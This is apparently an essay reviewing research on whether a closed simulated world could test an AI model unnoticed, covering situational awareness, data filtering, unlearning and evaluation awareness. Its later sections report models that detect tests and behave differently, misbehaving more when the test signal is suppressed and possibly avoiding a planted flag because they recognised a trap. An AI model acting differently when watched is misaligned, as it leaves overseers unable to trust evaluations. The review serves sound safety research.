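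Newer models score higher overall. TakeoverBench's *Situational Awareness* leaderboard lists Claude 3 Opus at 67% on SAD-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro at 79% and Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, at 85%. It lists no models from 2026. A model that guessed on both kinds of stage question and answered everything else perfectly would average between 72% and 79%, depending on how one weights the tasks, so Claude Opus 4.5 must have done better than guessing on at least some of the stage questions. However, the questions have been public since 2024 and may have been in its training text, which could have raised its score. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) includes a check for this kind of contamination.

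The score may also overstate self-locating knowledge. The stage questions refer to "your development process", but a human engineer who knew how companies train models could answer many of them. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) suggests that SAD may partly measure general ability, because SAD scores rise moderately with scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

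According to the review, the evidence on situational awareness is conflicting and tilts slightly against current models having it. The review gives most weight to *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, in which Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues set models eleven practical tasks. It reports that models failed at tasks of this kind. However, the studies it counts against situational awareness all date from 2024 or 2025, and models have improved a lot since then.

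Some successors to SAD measure other kinds of self-knowledge. *AwarenessBench* (2026) includes a task in which a model receives a question and then, in a separate turn, judges whether it could have answered correctly. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) tests whether a model can predict its own response to a given input, which SAD does not cover. A model could do well on both tests without recognizing that its village was a simulation.

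### Developer, version and date

Asking a model who it is tests one part of self-locating knowledge. *The AI in the Mirror* (2025) describes a 2024 study in which only 4 of 48 models showed what the researchers called self-cognition, which included understanding that they were AIs and how people had developed them. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) asked ten newer models "Who are you?" ten times each. Nine named the right model family every time. The tenth, a Chinese model called GLM, identified itself as Claude in half its answers.

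GLM may have learned to call itself Claude from Claude's answers in its training text. That would fit the suspicion that models memorise a reply instead of forming a belief, since a model that changes its name between conversations hardly has a settled view of who it is. But the mistake would make little difference to a closed simulation, because Claude is a language model too. A model playing a villager would still know that it was a language model, even if it thought it was Claude.

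Models have more trouble identifying their own version. While trying to guess which model had written a text, GPT-5 dismissed "gpt-5" as a fake name because it believed OpenAI had not released such a model, which was presumably true when its training text ended. Gemini 3's confusion about the date, which led it to treat real news as fiction, probably has a similar cause. Developers can correct such mistakes by putting the version and date into the context, but a simulated villager's context would not include them.

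Models are also poor at recognising their own writing. Bai and colleagues showed each of ten models texts by all ten and asked it to pick the author from a list. The models were right 10% to 11% of the time, about as often as guessing would be. At least 94% of their answers named a GPT or Claude model. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) cites one other study that found some ability, one that found none and one with mixed results. A model placed in a village whose inhabitants get their lines from a language model would have a strong clue about where it was if it recognised the style.

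A model that fails to name the author of a text may still have picked up the clue. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) had GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 write short German chat messages that were meant to sound human, and mixed them with messages by students. When later asked whether a human or an AI had written each message, GPT-5.4 attributed at most 7% of its own messages to an AI, and Claude Opus 4.6 at most 14%. Yet Claude's confidence ratings put a randomly chosen AI message and a randomly chosen human message in the right order 69% to 90% of the time, depending on the prompt.

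### Before and after later training

If self-locating knowledge came mainly from later training, developers could perhaps avoid it by putting a base model, which has had only pretraining, into the village. The few direct comparisons between base models and those with later training are inconclusive. On TakeoverBench's leaderboard, the chat version of Llama 2 scores 1 point higher than the base version at the largest size and 7 points higher at the middle size, but 8 points lower at the smallest. These are old models, and all scored between 39% and 51%.

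Later training made a clearer difference to how well a model recognises its own writing. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) describes a study by Ackerman and colleagues in which the chat version of Llama 3 8B could do this on several tasks, while the base version did poorly.

Base models may still hold relevant information that their answers don't reveal. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* found that the internal activity of two Olmo 3 base models already differed between test questions and ordinary conversations, and that the difference became clearer after later training. This falls short of self-locating knowledge, because a system can distinguish test questions from conversations without representing who is being tested.

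Laubrock compared how well six base models and their later versions could tell AI writing from human writing. Simple classifiers that used the models' internal activity separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' own answers did not, and later training made those answers worse on average. Later training improved several models' answers on another task, judging whether negated statements were true. In both cases, it mainly changed how a model used what it already represented. If self-locating knowledge works the same way, a base model's failure to identify itself as a language model would be weak evidence that it lacks this information.

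### From an odd village to a suspected test

Suppose the miller in the simulated village keeps answering questions about the flood in the same words. For a web-trained model to conclude that it is in a test, it would have to do three things:

1. Recall that developers test AI systems in simulations.
2. Recall that it is an AI system.
3. Match the repetitive miller, and whatever else seems odd, to what it knows about such simulations.

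The evidence for the first step is good. Even Claude 3 Haiku answered most questions about language models correctly, and the web contains a lot of writing about AI testing.

Most current assistants easily recall that they are AI systems when asked. Nobody in the village will ask, and the developers may have told the model to play a blacksmith. Under Anthropic's persona selection model, "I am an AI" might be something the assistant character knows, so a model playing a blacksmith might not use it. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) describes an opposing view, in which the underlying model is itself an agent that only plays the part of the assistant. Such an agent would presumably know what it was in every role. Role-play experiments by Han and colleagues suggest that a role does not reliably stop a model from using what it knows, but they tested facts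 about the world, not about the model.

The evidence supports the matching step least. This step requires a model to judge its current situation, and the models in the December 2025 run did worst on that sort of question. A model can also notice that something is artificial and still misidentify what it is. Google DeepMind found from Gemini's reasoning that the model often mistook contrived tests of its conduct for "capture the flag" challenges, which are hacking puzzles.

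A character test could still be useful if the model mistook its village for a puzzle, since the model would not know what its judges were looking for. But the world would not be closed, because the model would already believe that somebody outside the village had set the puzzle.

Models that reason in writing should combine the steps more easily than GPT-3 did, since Berglund and colleagues did not allow written reasoning. A model that has written down "AI systems are tested in simulations" and "I am an AI system" no longer has to combine them from memory. But the operators could also read this reasoning and might stop the simulation in time.

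A long simulation also gives the model many chances. Suppose it has a 1% chance of putting the steps together on any given day. If the days are independent, its chance of doing so at least once in a year is 1 − 0.99³⁶⁵, or about 97%. The days might not be independent, because a model that overlooks the miller's repetition on Monday may overlook it for the same reason every day. But a villager with a running record of its thoughts, like the characters in Smallville, would have to put the steps together only once.

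## Can knowledge of our world be kept out of a model?

A villager trained on web text has read about AI testing, and it needs to connect that reading with the miller's repetition only once. A villager that had never read about AI testing, or about computers at all, could not make that connection. Developers can try to produce such a model by filtering its training text, by using only text written before a chosen year, or by training on everything and then removing what they do not want. Researchers have tried all of these methods, mostly to study the past or to keep models from helping people make weapons. None was trying to build a closed simulated world, but their results give some idea of how well these methods could work for that purpose.

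### Filtering out a subject

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) set out to train language models that know little about the biology behind biological weapons. They had an existing model list key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, and a program searched the whole training text for those terms. Documents with fewer than two of them stayed in. The rest went to a classifier, a small model trained to recognise dangerous biology, and the program deleted those that scored above a threshold. The word search takes little computing and let more than 90% of the documents skip the classifier, so the classifier used less than 1% as much computing as training did.

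The strictest version skipped the classifier and deleted every document the word search flagged, 8.42% of the pretraining documents. The models had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens. On a test that made them judge each possible answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance on questions about the removed biology. Their scores on other subjects did not noticeably drop.

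The filtered models also resisted relearning the removed subject, dangerous biology. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them on 305 million tokens about it, and the resistance was still substantial after 10,000 training steps. At Cannell's rate of 300 tokens a minute, reading that much would take almost two years nonstop. A simulated village would expose a model to much less of this material, since nobody there would teach the subject. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text instead, the missing knowledge did not appear at all.

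The filtered models could still use the missing knowledge when it was supplied in their context. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that were hard for a non-expert but trivial for anyone who had the right scientific abstract. With the abstract in context, both filtered and unfiltered models did well. This helps the plan to train a model on an invented world and give it real facts only when a job requires them, because the model could apparently use those facts. But it is also a problem for the operators of a closed simulation, because a filtered model playing a villager could use any page about computers that got in.

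O'Brien and colleagues could block this with circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that scrambles a model's internal processing of a chosen subject. But when they fine-tuned a model on the subject and also gave it the abstract, all of their defences failed.

O'Brien and colleagues also had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the documents on dangerous biology to make them false, then mixed the results into the training text. This did not convincingly improve on filtering alone, and fine-tuning filtered models on the false documents often raised their scores on the real subject. The researchers suspect that the documents made these models familiar enough with the field to guess well, and that falsehoods written one document at a time did not teach the models a coherent set of beliefs. If both suspicions are right, a corpus about an invented world would have to be consistent, and it might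 still teach a model something about our world if it borrowed much of our vocabulary.

### Filtering word by word

Deleting whole documents wastes useful text. An article about growing vegetables without soil may mention food poisoning in a single sentence, and a document-level filter for medical text must either delete the article or keep the sentence. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They tried to remove medicine, a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, while keeping biology.

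They compared two ways of doing this. In one, the model could still read the medical tokens, but training did not adjust its weights to predict them. In the other, a blank marker replaced each medical token, so the model never saw it. To measure the effect, they worked out how much computing the filter had in effect wasted:

slowdown = computing spent on the filtered model ÷ computing an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well

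For the largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, blanking out tokens gave a slowdown of more than 7,000 times, compared with about 30 times for deleting whole documents. The filtered model also scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. It did slightly worse in biology, but not noticeably worse in other subjects.

The slowdown grew with model size across models from 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. This is encouraging because any model worth testing in a simulation would be far larger. Rathi and Radford also found that a poor classifier can still filter effectively if developers set it to remove anything doubtful, though this removes more harmless text and makes training more expensive.

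### Models whose text stops in the past

Dated-text models are trained without text from after a certain year, and they can be strikingly ignorant of what came later. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) describes a small model of Classical Chinese that was asked about modern technology. It answered in flawless grammar, but explained the internet in the language of Qing dynasty manufacturing quotas and artificial intelligence in terms of Buddhist wisdom and karma.

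Several larger models have appeared since 2025. Besides talkie, whose text ends in 1930, they include Ranke-4B, a family of models with 4 billion weights and cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. According to *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which presents similar models for Polish, the Ranke models trained on 80 billion tokens. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, built another, TypewriterLM, and compared it with other dated models and two modern ones:

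| Model | Text ends | Weights | Training text | Easy science questions | Events before cutoff | Events after cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | 55.8% | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens | 43.3% | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29 billion | 22 billion tokens | 36.7% | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.55 billion | modern text | 50.8% | not tested | not tested |
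| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | modern text | 77.4% | not tested | not tested |

The science questions are multiple-choice and meant for schoolchildren. The last two columns give the share of historical events for which a model's chat version gave some correct detail that was not in the question.

talkie needed 13 billion weights to do slightly better than a modern model an eighth of its size, which suggests that leaving out the modern world is expensive. Levine and colleagues made a fairer comparison by training a modern twin of talkie, with the same design and the same amount of computing, on text from the web. The twin did better on average, but discarding questions that made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. On basic language understanding and arithmetic, the two were similar.

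Bad scans cause part of what remains. Every text from before 1931 started out on paper, and the software that turns pages into text makes many mistakes. In experiments by Levine and colleagues, models trained on such scans learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same pages. Simple automatic cleaning raised the figure to about 70%.

Models trained on old text are also at a disadvantage when test questions are written in modern terms. Luo and colleagues took a test about everyday situations and rewrote some of the questions in the settings and prose of an earlier age, for example by replacing cookies with biscuits baking at the hearth. Qwen3-4B's score fell from 66.2% to 54.0%, while talkie's rose from 51.2% to 52.3%. talkie still scored slightly lower despite being the larger model, but its ignorance of the modern world seems to have hurt its performance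 less than the table suggests.

### How the future gets in

The same talkie whose output described a second world war as unlikely also contains some details of that war, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues had screened the training text with a program that looked for anachronisms, but it missed some. Modern text can get in when a library catalogue gives a modern book the wrong date, or when an old book has a new introduction and footnotes. Newer scanning software, which uses language models, makes fewer mistakes but sometimes inserts modern facts that aren't on the page.

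Luo and colleagues traced two leaks to their sources. TypewriterLM, which was meant to have no knowledge of events after 1913, gave 1918 as the year Czechoslovakia became a republic. The likely source was a volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States*. The library had recorded the year the series began, 1882, and the filter treated this as the volume's publication year. An early version of the model could also describe the Civil Rights Act of 1964, because the filter made the same mistake with the journal of the House of Representatives, which began in 1789.

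Another model, trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, sometimes produced the words "Digitized by Google". In a closed simulation this would be a worse leak than any date, because it would hint to a simulated villager that someone outside its world had processed all the text it had learned from.

A low rate of correct answers about events after a model's cutoff suggests clean training text only if the model retains much of that text. In the table, talkie supplied correct details for about half the events before its cutoff and for only about 9 of the 1,025 after it. A smaller model in the same test supplied none for later events, but it could recall almost nothing about its own period either. If larger models retain more of their training text, they will probably also retain more of the misdated pages.

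Researchers also check a cutoff by measuring how badly a model predicts descriptions of later events. They add up the loss over each description and divide by its length:

surprise = total loss ÷ (ln 2 × number of bytes)

For talkie's base model, this comes to 1.14 bits per byte for events before the cutoff and 1.61 for events after it. Such a rise is weaker evidence than it looks, because later writing may simply be harder to predict. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which tests a Classical Chinese model with a cutoff of 1840, found that a different model's surprise at court annals also rose after 1840, by a factor of 1.09, even though its training collection included those annals.

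Even perfectly dated text would not be enough, because developers usually want a model that follows instructions, and training it to do so can introduce modern habits. Levine and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade talkie's answers, then trained talkie on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. They acknowledge that this inevitably gives talkie some modern habits. After this process, an earlier version answered in numbered lists like those on a modern website.

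Luo and colleagues took more care with TypewriterLM. They accepted an example answer only if its words came from a passage written before 1913, apart from a short list of words like "the" and "this". *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) similarly limits each model's examples to text from before that model's cutoff, though its cutoffs are more recent. In at least one comparison, Luo and colleagues' restriction did little harm to answer quality. A judge preferred TypewriterLM's answers 46.5% of the time over those of GPT-1900, which had learned from answers that a modern model wrote freely. But a modern model still had some influence on TypewriterLM, because Claude Opus wrote the questions for its first thousand examples, although people checked them. Luo and colleagues add that modern values could have got in undetected, since their tests are about events.

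### Removing knowledge after training

It would be much cheaper to remove the knowledge from an existing model, which is called unlearning. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) gives the usual standard for success, which is that the model should behave much like one trained from scratch without the unwanted text.

Rathi and Radford tried a leading method called RMU on medicine. It adjusts the weights so that medical text produces random internal activity, while other text produces the same activity as before. The treated model was at first much worse at predicting medical text than any filtered model, but it improved almost at once when they fine-tuned all the models on medical articles. The model whose medical tokens they had blanked out needed 13 times as many tokens as the RMU model to catch up with an ordinary model, and the model trained on filtered documents needed 1.5 times as many.

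So a model can appear to know nothing about a subject and still have most of what it needs to recover the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues report that several hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer, consistently undo existing methods of this kind. The fine-tuning text does not have to be about the removed subject. When they fine-tuned a model on Wikipedia, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, though the same fine-tuning had left their filtered models unchanged. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* also finds that harmless text can bring back forgotten material, and traces the effect to syntax. If that is right, everyday conversation in a simulated village might revive a model's knowledge of computers even if no villager ever mentioned one.

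Other recent work has found similar trouble:

- Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *The Unseen Threat*, studied image-recognition models that had supposedly forgotten certain pictures, and found that they could still recognise slightly altered versions.
- *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) presents a method designed to make relearning slow. It worked less well on an image generator when the relearning used Adam, a very common training algorithm.
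- *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) describes an attack in which unlearning appears to succeed but a hidden trigger in the prompt brings the knowledge back.

Two of these concern images, so they are only indirect evidence about what a language model would retain.

### Would a long life in the village make a model forget?

A model that kept training for years in a simulated village without computers might gradually forget what it had read about them. Nobody appears to have tested this directly. The results on unlearning make it doubtful, because knowledge comes back quickly even after methods designed to remove it, and living in the village would only leave the knowledge unused.

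Jain and colleagues (2023), quoted by O'Brien and colleagues, found that fine-tuning seldom changes a model's underlying abilities. It typically adds a thin "wrapper" that hides them, and a little training on a relevant task revives them. If so, a model that had stopped mentioning computers after twenty simulated years would most likely still know about them and have learned only not to mention them.

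Still, models forget some facts during pretraining as they learn others, and a much longer simulation than anyone has run might have a similar effect. Developers could test this by taking a copy of the model out of the village, fine-tuning it on a small amount of text about computers, and comparing its progress with that of a similar model that had never read about them. If the copy learned much faster, the original had not really forgotten about computers. The copy would have to stay out of the village afterwards.

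### Working out what is missing

Even if the filter works perfectly, a clever model might still infer what the developers removed. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on the distances between known cities and a mystery city labelled only with a code number. Each distance was in a separate document, and no single distance was enough to identify the city. The model could afterwards say that the city was Paris and answer questions about it without writing out any reasoning. This kind of inference was unreliable, especially with smaller models and more complicated patterns.

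This shows that deleting every explicit statement of a fact may not keep the fact out of a model. But the model had already learned about Paris in pretraining, so it only had to match the clues to a place it could name. A model that had never encountered computers would have to come up with the idea of a computer before it could match clues to it.

Rathi and Radford cite this work when they warn that a model that reads medical words but is never trained to predict them might still learn something about them from the surrounding text. In their own experiments, a simple classifier that read the models' internal activity could separate medical words from other words almost as well in a filtered model as in an unfiltered one, and the difference shrank as models grew. It did worse at separating neurology from infectious disease. Rathi and Radford think the models distinguish material they have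 trained on from material they have not. A villager with the same ability might find the word "computer" strange without knowing what a computer was.

Models trained only on text from before a certain date allow a harder test, because their training text doesn't contain the answer under another name. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) mentions a recent attempt at such a test, Michael Hla's project Machina Mirabilis. It also suggests a variant in which researchers put an AI into an artificial world with hidden laws and see whether it can discover them.

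Hla's GPT-1900 models show how difficult it is to run the test cleanly. One of them, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, learned through reinforcement learning to explain observations that contradict nineteenth-century physics, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. But Hla writes in the description of another model, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, that the standard GPT-1900 base includes some data from after 1900. Hla built a stricter version without that data. A good answer from the standard version might therefore be recalled from the later data. Reinforcement learning could also leak modern physics into the model, because if whoever scores the answers knows modern physics, high scores will steer the model towards it.

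These models also get a lot of help, because a researcher who knows the answer has picked out the few observations that matter. A villager would have to notice on its own which of many details was worth explaining. On the other hand, a model with 3 billion weights is very small by current standards, so its failures would be weak evidence about what a leading model could infer.

talkie has managed something more modest. Levine and colleagues showed it several short programs in Python, a modern programming language, and asked it to write new ones. Given a function that moves each letter five places along the alphabet, it wrote the function that reverses this by changing a plus sign to a minus. All its correct programs were either one line long or small changes to an example, and its modern twin did far better. But talkie's results are slowly improving with scale, so a model with almost no knowledge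 of computers may not need many examples before it can do something with them.

The model has made less progress in working out its own situation. David Duvenaud, one of the model's developers, says in Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data Speaks Like the Most Old-Timey Guy Imaginable* that it does not yet seem clever enough to figure out when its training text ends.

### From one subject to a whole world

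Each of these experiments removed one subject or one period. To close a simulated world for a model that learns from human text, developers would have to remove knowledge of AI, computers and human beings together, and some of these are harder to remove than others.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best on precise knowledge that comes from a small share of the documents. It has been much less successful against general tendencies such as toxic language. Knowledge of how AI companies test their models is of the precise kind, so a filter might remove most of it without removing much else. That alone would make it harder for a villager to recognise a test.

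Removing references to computers would take much more filtering. The web is full of pages with instructions to click, download or log in, and a word search strict enough to catch them all would also delete a lot of useful text. An early cutoff date avoids the problem but leaves less to train on. Talkie's 260 billion tokens would be under 3% of a web corpus of, say, ten trillion. Levine and colleagues think they can collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, which they expect to be enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Such a model would be a great improvement on talkie but still far less capable than the models people now want to test.

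Filters also miss some text, and a small percentage of a very large corpus is a lot of text. Suppose text about computers and AI makes up 5% of ten trillion tokens and a filter catches 99% of it. The remaining 5 billion tokens would be about sixteen times the amount that O'Brien and colleagues used in trying to teach their filtered models dangerous biology. A model may learn less from scattered mentions of a subject than from concentrated text about it, but it can still learn something. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, a model from 2019, learned some basic French from scraps of it in English documents.

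Knowledge of human beings is the hardest to remove, because people wrote all the text. Filtering out every mention of people would leave little except mathematics and some natural science. An early cutoff date does not help, since old books describe people too. Text about an invented world could still reveal things about the people who wrote it.

A closed world also requires that the model not know certain things exist, which these experiments did not measure. The filtered models of Rathi and Radford did about as well as guessing on medical exams, yet one of them could still produce the sentence "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria", so it had some idea that cysts and bacteria exist. Similarly, a villager who knew too little about computing to pass any programming test might still have heard that machines can simulate a village.

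## Can models tell a simulation from real use?

Nobody has yet kept all knowledge of computers and people out of a capable language model, so any such model tested today has been trained on text about tests. The results can still be informative if the model cannot distinguish the test from real use. Researchers have measured how well models can distinguish the two, mostly with chats and coding tasks far shorter than a life in a simulated village.

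### Detecting a test and acting on it

Evaluation awareness can mean the ability to tell tests from real use when asked. It can also mean a tendency to raise the possibility of a test unprompted, or to behave differently because of it. The headline of Nolan (2025), *‘I think you’re testing me’*, quotes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had this tendency. A model can have the ability without the tendency, like a bank clerk who recognises a mystery shopper and serves her like anyone else.

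Researchers usually report the ability as an AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". This is the probability that the model finds a randomly chosen test more suspicious than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Suppose a model answers five questions about each of four transcripts, and a transcript's score is the share of answers that call it a test. The two tests score 1.0 and 0.6, and the two real conversations score 0.8 and 0.2. There are four ways to pair a test with a real conversation, and the test scores higher in all of them except 0.6 against 0.8:

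AUROC = pairs in which the test scores higher ÷ all pairs = 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75

A tie would count as half a pair. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and perfect sorting gives 1.0. Only the order matters, so a question that raises the model's suspicion of every transcript by the same amount does not change the result.

### Sorting transcripts on request

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham and colleagues, 2025) was the first large measurement of whether models can tell tests from real use. Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked nine leading models which were tests. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, who set out to improve on the method in *EvalDetectBench* (2026), report that the best AUROC among those nine models was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work.

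EvalDetectBench has 746 transcripts, of which 413 come from tests and 333 from real chats and coding sessions. Twelve models read each transcript and answered both direct questions, such as whether the conversation was an evaluation, and indirect ones, such as whether a subtly wrong answer would hurt anyone in the real world. The AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, so every model did much better than guessing. Scores rose with newer models in all three closed-source families, from 0.76 to 0.89 for Anthropic, 0.78 to 0.83 for OpenAI and 0.76 to 0.87 for Google. Age is not the only difference between the models, since Anthropic's lowest score came from Haiku 4.5, a small model. The best of the twelve, Claude Opus 4.6, is now several releases old, and its successors probably do better.

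Needham and colleagues picked the five questions that worked well for GPT-4.1 and put them to every model. A question that suits one model can leave another close to guessing, so the fixed set understated some models' AUROC by up to 0.08. In EvalDetectBench, Li and colleagues instead searched 20 questions for the best set of up to five for each model.

The other fault concerns the real conversations. All the judging models rated conversations with Claude as more lifelike than those with GPT or Gemini. Which AI was in the conversation explained 11.25% of the variation in their scores, so a careless mix of conversations can change which judge looks best. Li and colleagues devised a small statistical adjustment for this, but the range of 0.76 to 0.89 is from before it was applied.

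The answers also show that a model can regard the same task as both practical work and a test. When asked about the motivation for some coding and office tasks, GPT-5.4 almost never answered that it was a test, but when asked about their origin, it gave the test answer more than 89% of the time. A villager might likewise treat a sick goat as a real problem while assuming that the goat came from a benchmark.

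Li and colleagues treat their figures as an upper limit on how well models recognize tests unprompted, because a model that cannot recognize a test when asked is unlikely to do so unasked. This assumes that the models answer honestly, which nobody has checked.

### Exam format and internal signals

Many of these tests look like exams, and a model could recognise an exam without understanding much about its situation. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, using 37 open models with up to 32 billion weights. On 500 of Needham and colleagues' chat transcripts, 24 of the models did better than guessing. The best model scored 0.714, while people scored 0.819. Training a model to follow instructions added between 0.05 and 0.17 to its score, and making it ten times larger added about 0.07.

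Nayan and colleagues then used 5,733 prompts in which exam-style and casual wording each appeared in both tests and real use. The best AUROC dropped to 0.622. Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.676 to 0.508, hardly better than guessing, because it labelled nearly everything in exam format a test. High scores on ordinary transcripts are therefore little evidence that models like this one could identify a simulated village that contains no multiple-choice questions.

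The models' internal activity held more information than their answers did about whether a prompt was a test. When the researchers reworded a set of prompts, Gemma's accuracy fell from 57.5% to 33.8%, but a simple classifier reading its internal activity still separated tests from real use with an AUROC of at least 0.98. Laubrock's experiments with AI-written chat messages showed a similar gap between what a model represents and what it answers.

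*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, which appeared two months later, looked for such signals in six open models with 7 to 49 billion weights. The researchers took 16 pairs of prompts from an earlier study. The prompts in each pair differed only in wording such as "a real user" or "an AI evaluator". The researchers averaged the differences in internal activity between paired prompts, then scored prompts from benchmarks and real chats against that average. At each model's best layer, these scores separated an honesty test from real chats with an AUROC above 0.7.

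The models' answers rarely mentioned being tested. The researchers used another model to check answers to 1,000 prompts from the honesty test, and it found no sign of evaluation awareness in at least 93.9% of them. Answers were hardly more likely to mention testing when the model's internal signal for being tested was strongest. But when the researchers artificially strengthened that signal, the answers mentioned tests more often, so the signal can affect what a model writes.

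Both studies therefore suggest that a model may have detected a test even if it doesn't say so. They disagree about how clear the signal is, partly because Nayan and colleagues trained and tested their classifier on the same kind of prompt, while the August study derived its measure from 16 short pairs and applied it to unfamiliar benchmarks. They also disagree about the role of exam format. The August study argues that its measure is unlikely to detect only format, because the wording within each pair was matched. Matching the wording was a reasonable precaution, but the benchmark prompts and real chats that the study later compared still differed in topic, style and length. The August study also cites earlier work in which larger models were more aware of being tested, whereas Nayan and colleagues found that later training mattered more than size.

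### What changes when a model suspects a test

Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5, the report published with the model, states that the model mentions tests significantly more often than its predecessors. Its internal activity also largely distinguished tests from real use. But Anthropic has so far seen only modest effects on the model's behaviour.

According to Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, when Anthropic suppressed the internal signal in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share of cases in which the model mentioned a test fell from about 80% to between 0% and 40%, and misbehaviour rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%. Anthropic also found that the internal features that had grown stronger in training included one for "living in a simulation" and one for lessons or tests from fate or God. Cannell worried that simulated villagers might behave well because they expected a divine judgement,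 and a web-trained model apparently already has something like that idea.

Anthropic repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.6 and again found modest increases in some kinds of misbehaviour, as the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Mowshowitz predicted that later versions would get better at recognising tests and would mention them less often. The second prediction has not clearly come true. Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Opus 4.8* that Opus 4.8 mentioned tests more often than Opus 4.7, though one of Anthropic's measures showed the opposite.

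Nayan and colleagues pushed the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, towards "evaluation" and found that the model complied with harmful requests more often. Pushing the activity towards "deployment" made the model safer. The shift was up to 7.5 percentage points in each direction.

Their experiments with wording suggest why results might vary across models and tests. Across 35 models, compliance with harmful requests fell by an average of 4.8 points with a note that a grader would assess the answer, and by 5.8 points with a note that the situation was real. Calling the situation hypothetical raised compliance by 30 points in one model. Similarly, Gemini behaved better when it thought it was in a safety test and worse when it thought it was solving a puzzle. A model's behavior may depend more on what it thinks is being tested than on whether it suspects a test.

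A perfect score on a test is hard to interpret when the model has reasoned about how it would be graded. OpenAI gave its models difficult hacking puzzles, solved by finding a hidden string called a flag, and planted a second flag in the software that ran the test. GPT-6 Astra never tried to take the planted flag, while the earlier model Sol tried most of the time. But *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* points out that Astra reasoned about grading in at least half of the cases, so it may have avoided the planted flag because it recognised a trap.

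OpenAI calls such reasoning metagaming. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it advises readers to weigh the absence of failures against the findings on evaluation awareness. In separate tests, the evaluator Apollo Research saw signs of awareness in 41.1% of Astra's samples at high reasoning effort, according to Forkast. The signs can be hard to classify. OpenAI describes a model that called its situation both "the evaluation" and "the training environment". Either phrase would show that a simulated world was not closed to the model, since both imply people outside it.

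### Replaying real conversations

The strongest evidence that a simulation can pass for real use comes from OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying information and cut each one off after a user message. A model awaiting release then wrote the next reply. The researchers counted how often it misbehaved and, after the release, compared this with its rate of misbehaviour in real use. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations.

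To see whether the replay looked real, they compared GPT-5.2's behaviour in ordinary tests, real conversations and replayed ones:

| Sign of evaluation awareness | Ordinary tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| A fresh copy of the model calls the transcript a test | 98.9% to 100% | 5.38% |
| The model's reasoning mentions an alignment test | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| The model's reasoning discusses grading or oversight | 0.84% to 76% | 0.12% |

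All three rates in the replayed conversations were within 2.6 times the rate in real ones, so the fresh copy called at most about 14% of the replays a test. It recognised nearly all the ordinary tests, mainly by obvious signs such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py".

It also mistook some real conversations for tests, often when people were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork. These mistakes would matter if a model acted on such judgments. If one conversation in 1,000 were a test, fewer than 2% of the conversations it flagged would be tests.

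The comparison favoured the replay more than a test of a new model would. GPT-5.2 was continuing its own earlier conversations, whereas a new model would see an older model's replies in its context. Models are poor at recognising their own writing, so those replies may not help a new model much in detecting the replay, but EvalDetectBench found that the AI's style affects how real a conversation seems.

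The replays were also useful as forecasts. For kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, they predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. Williams and colleagues compared the replays with a set of prompts that had caused trouble before. Where both methods applied, the replays were right 92% of the time and the prompts 54%.

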